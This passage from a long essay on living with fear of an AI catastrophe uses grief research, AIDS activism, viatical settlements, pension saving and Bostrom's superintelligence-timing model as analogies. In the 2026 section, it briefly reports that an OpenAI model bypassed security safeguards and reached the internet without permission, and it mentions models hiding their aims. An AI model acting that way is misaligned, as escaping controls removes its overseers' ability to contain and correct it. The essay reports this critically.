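Pulling away isn't the better choice in any row. It might help a little in the middle row if Lindemann was right about the protective effect, but the later research gives her little reason to count on that. It can't help at all in the first row, which she thinks most likely. It does give her less pain this evening, but she could get some of that relief by crying for ten minutes after he is asleep or by talking to a friend.

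People can also withdraw by hiding what they feel. One of Duleba's readers wrote that he was still not okay, and that he envied his wife, who as far as he knew had never heard of the danger from AI. He was thinking of leaving LessWrong for good. Someone kindly replied that he seemed to be sparing his wife, and hoped he had someone else to talk to who already knew about the danger and wouldn't be harmed by hearing about it. Giving up a website that frightens him would probably do him good, but hiding a large part of his life from his wife could distance them from each other.

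Big decisions made in the first shock are another form of withdrawal. One of Lindemann's patients, a businessman of 52 whose wife had died in the fire, decided to sell his house and furniture and give away everything that reminded him of her. He needed long conversations to see that he was trying to escape his grief by making bad decisions. Someone who has just come to expect an AI catastrophe may do well to wait several months before selling a house, leaving a marriage or dropping out of university.

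### When grief needs treatment

Grief about the future can be painful without being an illness. It usually comes in waves, and between them a person can still laugh, work and look after her children. Psychiatrists now recognise prolonged grief disorder, but it can be diagnosed only after a death, so it doesn't cover grief about a possible future. A doctor would look instead for depression, an anxiety disorder or another treatable condition.

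Lindemann had already described several of the warning signs in his paper. He worried about mourners who withdrew from friends and relatives, who gave away their money and possessions or took up foolish business schemes, or who became restless and sleepless and blamed themselves bitterly. He thought the last group had a high risk of suicide. Self-blame deserves particular attention in people who work on AI risk, because someone who feels responsible for saving everyone can easily conclude that she has failed.

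Seeing a doctor is sensible after two weeks of low mood or loss of pleasure on most days, or sooner if a person can't sleep, can't work, or is drinking to get through the evening. Demoralisation is also worth mentioning to the doctor. Someone with thoughts of suicide needs help the same day, from a crisis line or the emergency services.

There is no proven treatment for anticipatory grief itself. *Caregiver anticipatory grief* reviews how clinicians help carers, which includes acknowledging the grief as legitimate, helping carers look after themselves, talking through the losses to come and rethinking their roles in the family. It finds that these methods still need rigorous trials. A therapist could do most of this for a client who expects an AI catastrophe without knowing anything about AI risk, and might start by asking whom the client has stopped seeing.

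## AIDS patients who expected to die and changed the outcome

Many people with AIDS had given up work, sold their life insurance and said their goodbyes before new drugs let them live in the late 1990s. They had to return to lives they had already given up, much as Lindemann's soldier came home to a wife who had finished mourning him. Other patients had spent those years campaigning for better treatment. People who expect an AI catastrophe can learn about planning from the patients who had prepared to die, and about influence from the ones who campaigned.

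### ACT UP and the drug regulator

AIDS is the late stage of infection with HIV, a virus that destroys white blood cells people need to fight other infections. Before any treatment existed, a person with AIDS could expect to live about two years, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Viatical settlements, life settlements and accelerated death benefit riders* (2025). In 1983, patients at a conference in Denver published a list of principles in which they rejected the word "victims" and asked for a say in every decision about the disease. The last right they claimed was to die, and to live, in dignity.

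ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, began in New York in March 1987. That same month the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, approved AZT, the first AIDS drug. AZT cost about $10,000 a year and held the disease back until the virus became resistant.

On 11 October 1988, about 1,500 activists gathered at the FDA's headquarters in Rockville, Maryland, for ACT UP's first national protest (ACT UP Oral History Project, *Seize Control of the FDA*). The afternoon before, the film historian Vito Russo had told a crowd in Washington that he was living with AIDS, not dying of it. The protesters blocked doors and roads. They wanted the FDA to approve drugs faster, give patients access after the first small safety trials, and stop trials in which some patients unknowingly took a placebo. According to WETA's *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters to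 Demand Action* (2025), they chanted that 52 people would die that day, or about 19,000 a year. Police arrested nearly 175 of them, most for loitering.

A year later the government accepted an idea from ACT UP called the parallel track. While a trial was still running, a drug's maker could give the drug free to patients who couldn't take part. About 16,000 people received the second AIDS drug, ddI, this way. Activists also taught themselves immunology and statistics, and some of them joined the committees that planned the government's AIDS trials.

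### Access and answers

Some of the same activists came to think their demands had been wrong or incomplete. Gregg Gonsalves, an ACT UP member who is now an epidemiologist at Yale, recalls the early mood in Highleyman's *AIDS Activists Pave the Way* (2021): "There was this narrative that the FDA was killing us." But much of the problem was that the drugs didn't work very well.

In 1992 the FDA wrote rules for accelerated approval, which let a company sell a drug once short trials had shown an improvement in a laboratory measure that was reasonably likely to predict a longer life. For AIDS the usual measure was the number of CD4 cells, the white blood cells that HIV attacks. The company had to promise to run trials afterwards to confirm that patients benefited.

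The first drug the FDA approved under these rules was ddC, made by Hoffmann-La Roche. Harrington (1996) recalls in *Access versus answers* that thousands of patients were already buying ddC on an underground market, in pills that contained anywhere from none of the drug to ten times the recommended dose. In the only solid trial, twice as many patients died in the first year on ddC alone as on AZT. Roche promised follow-up trials and, by Harrington's account, never ran them.

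Mark Harrington helped found the Treatment Action Group (TAG), which split from ACT UP in 1992. He and his colleagues thought that many activists wanted new drugs as early as possible and then lost interest in whether they worked. In 1994 Gonsalves sat on an FDA panel reviewing another drug, d4T. When the panel's chair asked about evidence, an FDA official said it was allowed but not required. Gonsalves felt unable to vote for approval.

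That June, TAG and three other groups asked the FDA's commissioner, David Kessler, not to invite an application for saquinavir, the first of a new class of drugs called protease inhibitors. Fewer than 300 patients had taken it, all for less than six months. Other activists were furious, and Harrington writes that TAG became the most unpopular AIDS organisation in the country. At an FDA hearing that September, scores of people spent two days attacking its position.

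The companies did change their trials, though. Roche doubled the size of one saquinavir trial to 3,000 patients. Abbott tested its protease inhibitor, ritonavir, in a trial that TAG had designed. Researchers randomly assigned patients to ritonavir or a placebo, and every patient could also take whichever older drugs they and their doctors preferred. This let the researchers measure what ritonavir added without requiring anyone to go untreated. In February 1996 Abbott announced that ritonavir had halved the risk of death over six months in people with advanced AIDS.

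### The fall in deaths

Doctors soon learned to combine a protease inhibitor with two older drugs, because a virus that could resist one of them was unlikely to resist all three. US deaths with HIV recorded as the underlying cause fell from about 43,100 in 1995 to 31,100 in 1996 and 16,500 in 1997, a drop of more than 60% in two years. Better prevention and care account for some of the drop, but they had been improving for years and could hardly have cut deaths so suddenly.

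Gonsalves writes in The Nation's *Patient Rights Groups Are Learning the Wrong Lessons From ACT UP* that close to 400,000 Americans had died by then. He learned he had HIV shortly before the new drugs arrived and has taken pills every day since 1996.

People dispute how much credit the activists deserve. The protease inhibitors came from company laboratories, where chemists designed molecules to fit an enzyme that the virus needs. Merck's scientists had published the enzyme's structure in 1989. At an event marking 30 years since the protest, Kessler seemed to suggest that the FDA would have approved the life-saving drugs in due time anyway. Peter Staley, an ACT UP veteran, told POZ, a magazine for people with HIV, that Kessler had written the activists out of the story.

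Kessler has a point about the FDA, which approved AZT when ACT UP was only days old. But a regulator who can move quickly doesn't always do so, and Staley is right that ACT UP designed the parallel track. About 26,600 fewer Americans died of AIDS in 1997 than in 1995, or about 2,200 fewer a month. At that rate, if pressure from patients brought the new drugs into use just three months sooner, it saved about 6,600 lives. Nobody can measure how much sooner the drugs came into use because of that pressure.

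The activists' influence on trials is easier to trace because Harrington can name the trials that changed. He calls the effort "at least a qualified success", though he is judging his own campaign.

Gonsalves also regrets some of what followed. Drug companies and politicians who wanted looser rules took up the slogan that the FDA was killing people, and he thinks Americans now get drugs faster while knowing less about them. People with ALS, the most common form of motor neurone disease, campaigned hard for the drug Relyvrio, and the FDA approved it in 2022 based on one small trial. A larger trial found no benefit, and the company withdrew it in 2024. The patients had organised well, but nobody had yet found a drug that worked much better. The AIDS campaign is the famous one partly because researchers did find effective drugs.

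### Selling a life insurance policy

Many patients with AIDS needed money more than life insurance. In one survey of nearly 2,000 of them, money was the largest worry, and almost a third lived on $500 a month. For some, a life insurance policy was their only large asset. In a viatical settlement, a patient sold the policy to an investor, who paid at once, took over the premiums and collected the insurance when the patient died. The name comes from *viaticum*, Latin for provisions for a journey and the Catholic word for communion given to the dying.

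Buyers usually wanted someone with less than three years to live. They paid between 50% and 80% of the sum insured, with higher prices for shorter prognoses. M. Bryan Freeman, who brokered some of the earliest sales, says in Wink Intel's *The Gay Men Who Have Lived for Years With Someone Waiting* (2018) that all his first clients had HIV.

Daniel, an invented example, is 34 and has AIDS. In early 1995, his doctor expects him to live about two years. He sells his $100,000 life insurance policy to an investor for $65,000, and the investor takes over the premiums of $1,200 a year.

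| If Daniel lives for | Investor pays in total | Investor's profit | Return per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $66,200 | $33,800 | 51% |
| 2 years | $67,400 | $32,600 | 22% |
| 10 years | $77,000 | $23,000 | 2.8% |
| 20 years | $89,000 | $11,000 | 0.7% |
| 30 years | $101,000 | A loss of $1,000 | Below zero |

The investor profits most if Daniel dies soon. Daniel pays off $15,000 of debt and spends the other $50,000 over two years, or about $2,080 a month.

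Guellec's *Investing in Death Benefits* describes a real seller named Kendall, whose buyers paid him about six months before researchers presented the new drugs at a Vancouver conference in the summer of 1996. Soon afterwards Dignity Partners, one of the largest buyers, stopped buying policies from people with AIDS (Los Angeles Times, *Servicing Terminally Ill*). *Technology, Monopoly, and the Decline of the Viatical Settlements Industry* studied more than 12,000 sales and found that prices fell by more than longer life expectancy could explain. By 2000, investors could buy insurance against sellers living longer than expected (Los Angeles Times, 2000).

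### People who had planned to die

People who sold their life insurance and survived have had to live with knowing that a stranger was waiting to profit from their deaths. By 1997 Daniel is much healthier, but he has no savings and has missed two years of work. No insurer will sell him a new policy he can afford, so his partner would get nothing if he died.

Most of what we know about people who spent their savings comes from interviews, and journalists tend to pick the most striking stories. Researchers have studied employment more carefully. In a 2004 study of men with HIV, Judith Rabkin and colleagues found that those who relied on disability benefits or had long-lasting low mood tended to work less. Some of these men were probably also sicker. But going back to work could be risky, since a man who gave up his benefits might lose his health insurance and then fall ill again.

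Daniel's survival doesn't make his sale a mistake. His doctor's forecast was sound, but only for the treatments available in 1995, a limit Gould had noticed in the forecast for his own cancer. The money paid Daniel's debts and gave him two comfortable years. He could have kept back a quarter of the price, $16,250, in case he lived, but that would have cut his monthly spending to about $1,400, a large sacrifice for someone who is nearly certain to die.

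### Saving when the world may end

Some people who expect an AI catastrophe also plan as if they will not grow old. In 2022 an alignment researcher at a party in London told another guest that nobody at his workplace put more than the minimum into a pension, because they doubted they would need it. This is a single remark about one workplace, which the guest wrote down later from memory. An older example comes from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* that staff at the RAND Corporation, who worked on American nuclear strategy, famously did not pay into their retirement accounts. Most of them presumably lived to retirement age and regretted not saving.

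Mowshowitz thinks AI is very likely to kill everyone if people build a superintelligence reasonably soon, but he still tells worried readers to save nearly as much as they otherwise would. He also advises against taking on debt, other than a mortgage, in the hope of never repaying it. Someone with a loan due in 2033 who means to repay it if the world is still there has to start preparing now, so the loan gives her very little extra to spend.

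Mowshowitz mainly argues that spending as if there were no tomorrow can be fun for a week or a month but not for years, and that a person who isn't ready for an ordinary future will come to fear it too. She may also become unable to admit she was wrong because she would lose too much by doing so. He saw this happen to people he knew, one of whom now says that the beliefs she acted on made little sense. He also argues that money is useful in many strange futures as well as in normal ones. An American who needs her retirement savings early can usually get them within about a week, for a 10% penalty plus tax.

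A rough calculation shows how much the size of p(doom) matters. For each dollar a person could either spend today or save:

value of saving a dollar = (1 − p) × growth × need

Here p is the chance of a catastrophe before she retires. Growth is how many times the dollar multiplies by then, after inflation, and need is how much more a dollar will matter to her in old age than now. A result above 1 means saving is better than spending.

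Marta, the fictional tester of AI models, saves $800 a month. Suppose a dollar she saves now will double by the time she retires. The first $300 a month would pay for heating and food in old age, so each of those dollars will matter three times as much then as now. The other $500 would pay for comforts, which are worth about the same at any age.

| | No catastrophe expected | 20% chance | 80% chance |
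|---|---|---|---|
| First $300 a month | 6.0 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| Other $500 a month | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

A colleague who puts the chance at 20% should keep saving the full $800. Marta, who puts it at 80%, should keep saving the first $300 and could spend the other $500 on the years with her son. By this calculation, the London researchers who paid in only the minimum were saving about the right amount if they were as pessimistic as Marta. If her employer matches her first contributions, their expected value doubles. The calculation assumes money is worthless after a loss of control, which may be too pessimistic.

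At 85% even the first $300 would fail the test, with a value of 0.9. But few people can tell 80% from 85% when estimating something that has never happened, so it would be unwise to stop saving altogether over that difference. Mowshowitz's point about fear of an ordinary future also counts in favour of saving the $300.

Marta has an advantage over Daniel, who could never buy his policy back. If nothing terrible has happened by the time she is 48, she can look at the odds again and save more, though she will have lost ten years of investment growth. Leaving a profession or deciding not to have children is harder to undo than skipping a pension payment. Mowshowitz thinks people who want children should have them, even if the world then ends, because he would much rather exist for a while than never exist.

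### Attempts to slow AI in 2026

ACT UP's members refused to treat the outlook for people with AIDS as fixed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, takes a similar view of AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wrote that people sometimes imagined building AI as rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, but that he had come to think people could change the size of the risk. He has a strong interest in believing this because his company builds AI, though that doesn't make it false. In 2026, people in the industry did begin to change their plans.

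On 28 July employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes the statement's main request, that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Amodei signed it, and a day later it had 1,224 signatures. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted the means to slow down if it became necessary, but were not yet asking for a slowdown.

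In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them bypassed security safeguards and accessed the internet without permission. The company wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, adds that after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work,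 and is moving more than 100 other employees.

Governments have asked for less. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists internal controls, a team to check them and outside audits among the promises, and notes that Trump called the approach "self-policing". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027.

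Critics doubt that any of this achieves much. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that the United States has far too short a lead over China to slow down that much alone, so the two countries would need an agreement. He wants companies to pause research on more capable AI as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. Mowshowitz adds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that when Anthropic races to build powerful AI to set a good example, it also pushes its competitors to race.

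In *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software developer who writes the blog Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see the new one. The company had told investors in October that it was delaying a model by more than a month. It released two models on 9 November, ten days before it listed its shares. The blogger believes Anthropic did delay something, because lying to investors is illegal, but thinks it lost little by the delay.

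Companies also worry about falling behind. The employees who signed the July statement accepted that no company could risk slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI complained that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals had comparable standards. Amodei has concluded that only a law will make every company comply, but Congress has not passed one.

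So people can change the timetable, by weeks or months at least. It is much less clear that they have changed the chance of a catastrophe. AIDS activists learned to be careful with CD4 counts, which could rise for a few weeks without patients living longer. A six-week delay is also easy to count and may also be a poor guide to survival. Anthropic's delay would be better evidence if independent experts could report what the extra weeks had achieved, such as whether the company had got better at detecting a model that was hiding its aims.

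### Where AIDS and AI differ

With both AIDS and AI, the people who believed they were in danger organised first, but the AIDS activists had far better proof. People with AIDS knew they were ill. A blood test could detect the infection from 1985, and by 1988 they were going to funerals every month. People frightened of AI have to persuade neighbours who feel well, using arguments that many experts reject.

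Doctors and scientists also wanted what the patients wanted, even when they disagreed bitterly about how to get it. No company made money from HIV itself, but AI companies make money from the technology that some of their own employees fear. Those employees may have to take positions that threaten their own salaries and shares. The 1,224 signatures on the statement suggest that many of them are willing to do so, at least while their employers approve, as OpenAI and Anthropic did by endorsing it.

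TAG is a closer parallel than ACT UP to the people worried about AI, who want companies to go slower. ACT UP at first wanted the government to go faster, while TAG asked the FDA to hold back a drug that frightened patients were begging for until somebody had shown what it did. Delay can harm patients in both cases. In the first *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. Slowing AI might delay cures, and some patients who are ill now would die waiting for them. How long a delay is justified depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much the extra time would lower the risk, neither of which anyone knows well.

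AZT alone was disappointing and ddC was worse, but AIDS researchers learned from both and tried again. People can do something similar with today's AI systems, as when OpenAI caught the model that had reached the internet. That may not be possible with a superintelligence people can't control, because the first failure could leave no chance to try again. People therefore have to learn from mistakes while AI systems are still weak enough to stop.

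Many of the Rockville protesters died before the new treatment arrived in 1996, including Vito Russo, who died in 1990. His work could still help strangers after his death, because AIDS never put most of humanity at risk. Someone who campaigns against an AI catastrophe could also die of something else first and leave the work to others. But if the catastrophe comes, her work can't save people later, as Russo's could. If she helps prevent it, she and her children are among the people saved.

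## Proposals that treat humanity as the patient: hospice and risky surgery

People with AIDS disagreed bitterly about how fast new drugs should arrive, but each patient could still decide whether to take them. Some writers treat humanity as a single dying patient that has to decide as a whole, and they reach opposite conclusions. Richard Smith, who edited the medical journal *The BMJ* until 2004, thinks humanity should stop looking for a cure and make itself comfortable. Nick Bostrom compares building a superintelligence to an operation whose possible benefit is so large that people should accept a high risk of dying from it.

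### Smith's argument for palliation

The disease in *Humanity is dying—it's time to switch to palliative care* (Smith, 2017) is environmental, and Smith doesn't mention AI. He credits the core of his argument to Alex Jadad, a palliative care doctor, and Murray Enkin, a retired obstetrician in his nineties who had just survived a major heart attack. Smith wrote that people had already crossed five of the nine "planetary boundaries", limits on things like climate change and species loss within which scientists think civilisation can flourish. Jadad and Enkin regard these as symptoms of an underlying illness, which is people's attachment to their territory, beliefs and way of life. They ask what would follow if everyone admitted that extinction within a few generations was the most likely outcome.

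Smith thinks humanity should then do what wise patients do at the end of their lives. He calls people who offer cures false prophets, including religious believers, scientists who trust in technology, economists and even his green friends. He compares war, regime change and engineering the planet to the toxic drugs and operations that make a dying patient worse. Jadad and Enkin would spend the money on transfers to people who need it and on affordable homes, and would have people live frugally instead of pursuing growth. Both men told Smith that accepting their own mortality and unimportance was liberating, and he feels the same.

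The forecast is the weak part. The scientists who maintain the list of boundaries counted four as crossed in 2015 and seven in 2025, so Smith was slightly ahead of them but right about the direction. But a boundary marks the edge of the conditions that scientists consider safe, so crossing one raises the risk of serious harm but doesn't establish that the species will die out or when.

Smith also claims more for palliative care than the evidence supports. He writes that switching from curative to palliative care almost always helps patients and, famously, may let them live longer. He names no study, but he is probably referring to the Boston lung cancer trial, which added palliative care to chemotherapy and didn't test stopping treatment.

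He also believes that none of the kinder measures can begin until people accept that death is close. But palliative teams help patients every day who don't accept this, and a government can build cheap homes without expecting extinction. Frugality, one of the main comforts that Jadad and Enkin recommend, is also a treatment, because it would ease the pressure on the climate and on other species.

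### Deep Adaptation

In 2018 Jem Bendell, then a professor of sustainability leadership at the University of Cumbria, made a similar argument about climate change in his paper "Deep Adaptation". He asked readers to reconsider their work and lives in the face of "inevitable near-term social collapse". By collapse he meant that people's normal ways of getting food, shelter, safety and meaning would break down, though not everywhere at once. He considered catastrophe probable and extinction possible. A journal's reviewers wanted major changes, so he published the paper through his university, and it reached hundreds of thousands of readers.

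Bendell advises people to ask what they most want to keep, what they need to give up to avoid making matters worse, and what older skills and habits they could bring back. He later added a question about whom to make peace with. These questions resemble those a doctor asks in a goals-of-care conversation. They fit his forecast of collapse better than they would fit extinction, because a collapse would leave survivors who would still need wells and neighbours they could trust.

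Climate scientists objected to the forecast. Michael Mann, a prominent climate scientist, told the BBC that there was no credible evidence that collapse was inevitable. In July 2020 three young researchers, Thomas Nicholas, Galen Hall and Colleen Schmidt, published a critique in openDemocracy. They argued that Bendell had relied on a few outlying claims, especially about a sudden release of methane from the Arctic seabed, which most specialists think unlikely. They also thought that telling people collapse was certain would discourage them from trying to prevent it. Bendell corrected parts of the paper soon afterwards but kept his conclusion. He has said that he supports cutting emissions, and some members of the protest movement Extinction Rebellion credited him with spurring them to act.

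The critics had the stronger scientific argument. Climate models suggest that the planet would more or less stop warming within a few decades once people stopped adding carbon dioxide to the air. Each tenth of a degree avoided means less harm, so there is no date after which treatment becomes pointless. The United Nations Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that existing policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100, which is dangerous but less than the world was heading for ten years earlier.

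Someone who thinks a superintelligence will either kill everyone or not can't take comfort in partial success, as she could with climate change, where each tenth of a degree of warming avoided helps. Her reason to keep going has to be the chance of success, which the two proposals about AI treat very differently.

### "Civilizational hospice"

A LessWrong commenter asked what people should do if Yudkowsky's pessimism was correct, without saying whether they shared it. They proposed "civilizational hospice". If nothing could save humanity, its last years should at least be comfortable, and people could help by giving to causes that relieve suffering now. The commenter mentioned GiveWell, a non-profit that looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, and thought preventing some malaria deaths might be the most valuable thing they had done that year.

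Donating bed nets makes sense at almost any p(doom). Suppose a net saves a three-year-old girl from malaria, and she would live another sixty years if there were no catastrophe. If everyone dies in ten years, the donation still gives her ten more years of life. That is a sixth of what it would otherwise give her, and a lot for a few thousand dollars.

The commenter went further, arguing that work on extinction risk was now worthless because the chance of success was zero. Yudkowsky himself doesn't put the chance at zero, and even a chance of one in two hundred is worth improving.

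The commenter also asked when such a hospice should open. Hospices normally take patients whose doctors expect them to live six months or less, but delaying a dangerous AI by even one year would give eight billion people another year each, as many years of life as saving more than 130 million children like the girl with the net. The commenter therefore thought that comfort should become the priority once nobody could delay the end any longer, and possibly before.

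That is a better test than the number of months left, because it depends on whether treatment can still achieve anything, but it is hard to apply. AI companies paused and postponed some of their work in 2026, which makes it difficult to claim that delay is already impossible, and humanity has no equivalent of a doctor who could certify that it was.

The comment also suggests, perhaps in jest, hastening other disasters. Hospice staff don't hasten death, and anyone who acted on the suggestion would be killing people because of a forecast that may be wrong.

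### Bostrom's risky operation

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, replies that if nobody builds it, everyone dies too. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from diseases of old age, and he thinks a superintelligence that did what people wanted could cure those diseases and make old bodies young again. He compares building one to risky surgery rather than to Russian roulette, in which a healthy player has nothing to gain. His patient has severe heart disease and can expect to live only a few more months without the operation. Surgery might kill her, but if it works she will have many good years.

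His simplest model offers two choices, to launch a superintelligence now or never to launch one. A launch increases average remaining life expectancy if

(1 − p) × L₁ > L₀

where p is the probability that the launch kills everyone, L₁ is life expectancy after a successful launch, and L₀ is life expectancy without one. Bostrom sets L₀ at 40 years, roughly the gap between the world's life expectancy at birth and its median age. For L₁ he supposes that everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, for as long as they lived. One divided by 0.0007 is about 1,400 years.

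If a launch has a 50% chance of killing everyone, it gives people 700 years of life on average. At 97% the average is 42 years, still more than the 40 they would have without a launch, and at 98% it is 28. The cut-off is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%, where 1,400 is the number of years people would live if the launch succeeded.

| Life expectancy after success | Highest acceptable p | Highest acceptable p if those years are twice as good |
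|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33% | 67% |
| 100 years | 60% | 80% |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 99% |

The 97% cut-off depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the cut-off would drop to a third. The 97% also comes from counting a year of life in the thirty-fourth century as equal to next year. In later versions of the model, Bostrom gives distant years less weight. At 3% a year, one of the rates he tries, the 1,400 years are worth about as much as 33 immediate ones and the 40 years about as much as 18, so the cut-off falls to about 44%. He also makes people in the model a little more cautious, because few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die on the spot.

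Smith and Bostrom mean different things when they describe humanity as dying. Smith expects the species to disappear, while Bostrom means that each person now alive will die. Those deaths don't make the species terminally ill, because without superintelligence children would go on being born. Bostrom's operation would treat eight billion mortal people by putting at risk a species that may be in reasonable health, although he thinks it faces growing dangers of its own.

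Bostrom can leave the species out of his analysis because he adopts a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He leaves the rival view, which also counts everyone who might be born later, for future work. He also sets aside questions such as whether we live in a simulation or whether digital minds could matter morally. He does not claim that the person-affecting view is the whole truth, and he writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy.

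### Why he still favours a short pause

A heart patient may benefit from waiting while surgeons become more skilful, but she could die in the meantime. Bostrom applies the same trade-off to the timing of an AI launch. Suppose launching today carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and each year of safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk. After one year the risk falls to 18% and the chance of success rises from 80% to 82%, a relative gain of 2.5%. But in his model one person in 40, also 2.5%, dies during that year and misses the cure. The gain and loss nearly cancel out, and the best wait is about eight months.

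If the risk starts at 50%, a year's work raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%. That gain far outweighs the deaths caused by the delay, so someone following the model would wait over nine years and launch with the risk at about 19%. If the risk starts at 5%, a year's work gains almost nothing, so they would launch at once.

Bostrom's model probably overstates the harm of waiting. It gives everyone the same one in 40 chance of dying each year, but 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or less than 1% of the people alive. Most people are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now. With a yearly death rate of about 1% and a starting risk of 20%, the best choice under his formula would be to wait roughly eight and a half years and launch when the risk had fallen to 8%.

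Bostrom, however, expects progress to be uneven. He thinks researchers will learn fastest after they have a system capable of superintelligence but before they release it widely, because they can then test the actual system and use it to help with the work. He guesses that very rapid progress would last weeks or months, fast progress would continue for about a year, and after several more years there would be little left to gain. He therefore recommends hurrying to develop the capability and then pausing for months or at most a few years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Anthropic's six-week delay came before pretraining, which is earlier than he thinks most useful.

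He worries about longer or earlier pauses. A pause that seems to have been pointless could make people unwilling to try again when it matters. Work could move to secret or military projects, and a temporary ban could become permanent. If chips kept improving during the pause, AI might leap forward dangerously when it ended. He is most comfortable with a leading company using up its lead by pausing, since that kind of pause ends when a competitor catches up. If American and Chinese projects were level, he would consider a short joint suspension of large training runs, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle.

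### Future generations

Bostrom also posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, with a note asking readers not to fixate on the numbers, and many of them attacked it. One critic found it bizarre to analyse the problem as though nobody cared whether humanity continued. He wrote that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked everything for a small chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago if they had.

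Bostrom answered that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as the whole of morality. He thought it should have some influence, like one party in a parliament, and wanted to know which policies it would support. He also pointed out that governments spend much more on present citizens than on people who may live in thousands of years. The critic agreed but said that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none.

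A reader who sided with Bostrom cited falling birth rates and a study by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not judge extinction to be uniquely bad when asked plainly. But more people did when the researchers asked them to think about its long-term consequences. Scheffler's infertility scenario also counts against Bostrom's assumption. If people would lose heart on learning that they were the last generation, then humanity's survival matters to people who already exist, and even a person-affecting view should take it into account.

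Another reader tested how much this changes the answer. He reprogrammed the basic timing model, finding a mistake in one of Bostrom's tables, and assumed that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for future generations. If the risk started at 20% and fell by a tenth each year, they would launch after 11 years instead of eight months. Their life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk of extinction at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%. If they would give up half their life expectancy, they would wait at least 28 years in every case Bostrom had listed.

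So a fairly mild concern for future people is enough to favor waiting a decade over rushing. People who might have lived would still die during that decade, and the critics say less about them. Bostrom is right that delay has victims too, if a superintelligence could and would cure them.

### The share of people killed

In a footnote, Bostrom notes that p, which he defines as the probability that everyone dies, could also stand for the expected share of people who die. The reader who had rerun the model saw that this second reading created a different problem. Under the simplest version of the model, it would be worth killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, because 3% of 1,400 is 42, which is more than 40.

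Almost nobody would accept that bargain. Yet the reader argued that, for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, it is better than Bostrom's gamble, because it always leaves about 240 million people alive, while the gamble has a 97% chance of leaving nobody. If the better option is horrible, it is hard to see how the worse one could be acceptable.

Bostrom replied that the simple model was meant to show only the effect on average life expectancy, and that it would be misleading to use it to call a 97% risk acceptable. The model does not account for how gains and losses are distributed. He added that killing people chosen by lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even when the averages are the same, and that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances.

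His answer about the simple model is fair, so nobody should quote the 97% as advice. The distinction between killing and allowing helps him less. A company that launches a system it believes has a 19% chance of killing everyone is acting, not just allowing something to happen. A surgeon also acts when she cuts a patient open, but people don't normally call her a killer if the patient dies, and an important reason is that the patient agreed to the operation.

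### Who could consent

Before an operation, a surgeon has to tell the patient what it may achieve, what could go wrong and what the alternatives are. A competent adult can then refuse, even if the operation would save her life, and nobody may overrule her on the grounds that the average patient would benefit. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, objected that Bostrom's analysis leaves out the patient's own preferences and gives the decision to a planner who adds up years of life. Bostrom answered that the patient would presumably make the final choice, and that working out the trade-offs could help her. He expected the real decision to come from processes that were neither ideal nor fully legitimate, and wanted to know how people might nudge them.

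This leaves open who the patient is. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who admires much of Bostrom's earlier work, objects in *Full speed ahead!* (2026) that the paper never mentions consent, an omission he finds shockingly elitist. He accepts that requiring consent from every person on earth would amount to a ban, so he asks instead for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept risks close to those in the model, and guesses that most would refuse even a 1% chance of everyone dying in 2030 in return for living to 1,000.

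He offers no survey for that guess, but a study Bostrom cites gives it some support. In a group of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Bostrom uses this to show that old people value staying alive, and it also suggests that they might be reluctant to gamble the time they have. The people who would have made decisions for them underestimated how unwilling the patients were to give up any time, and anyone who proposes to choose for all of humanity could make the same mistake.

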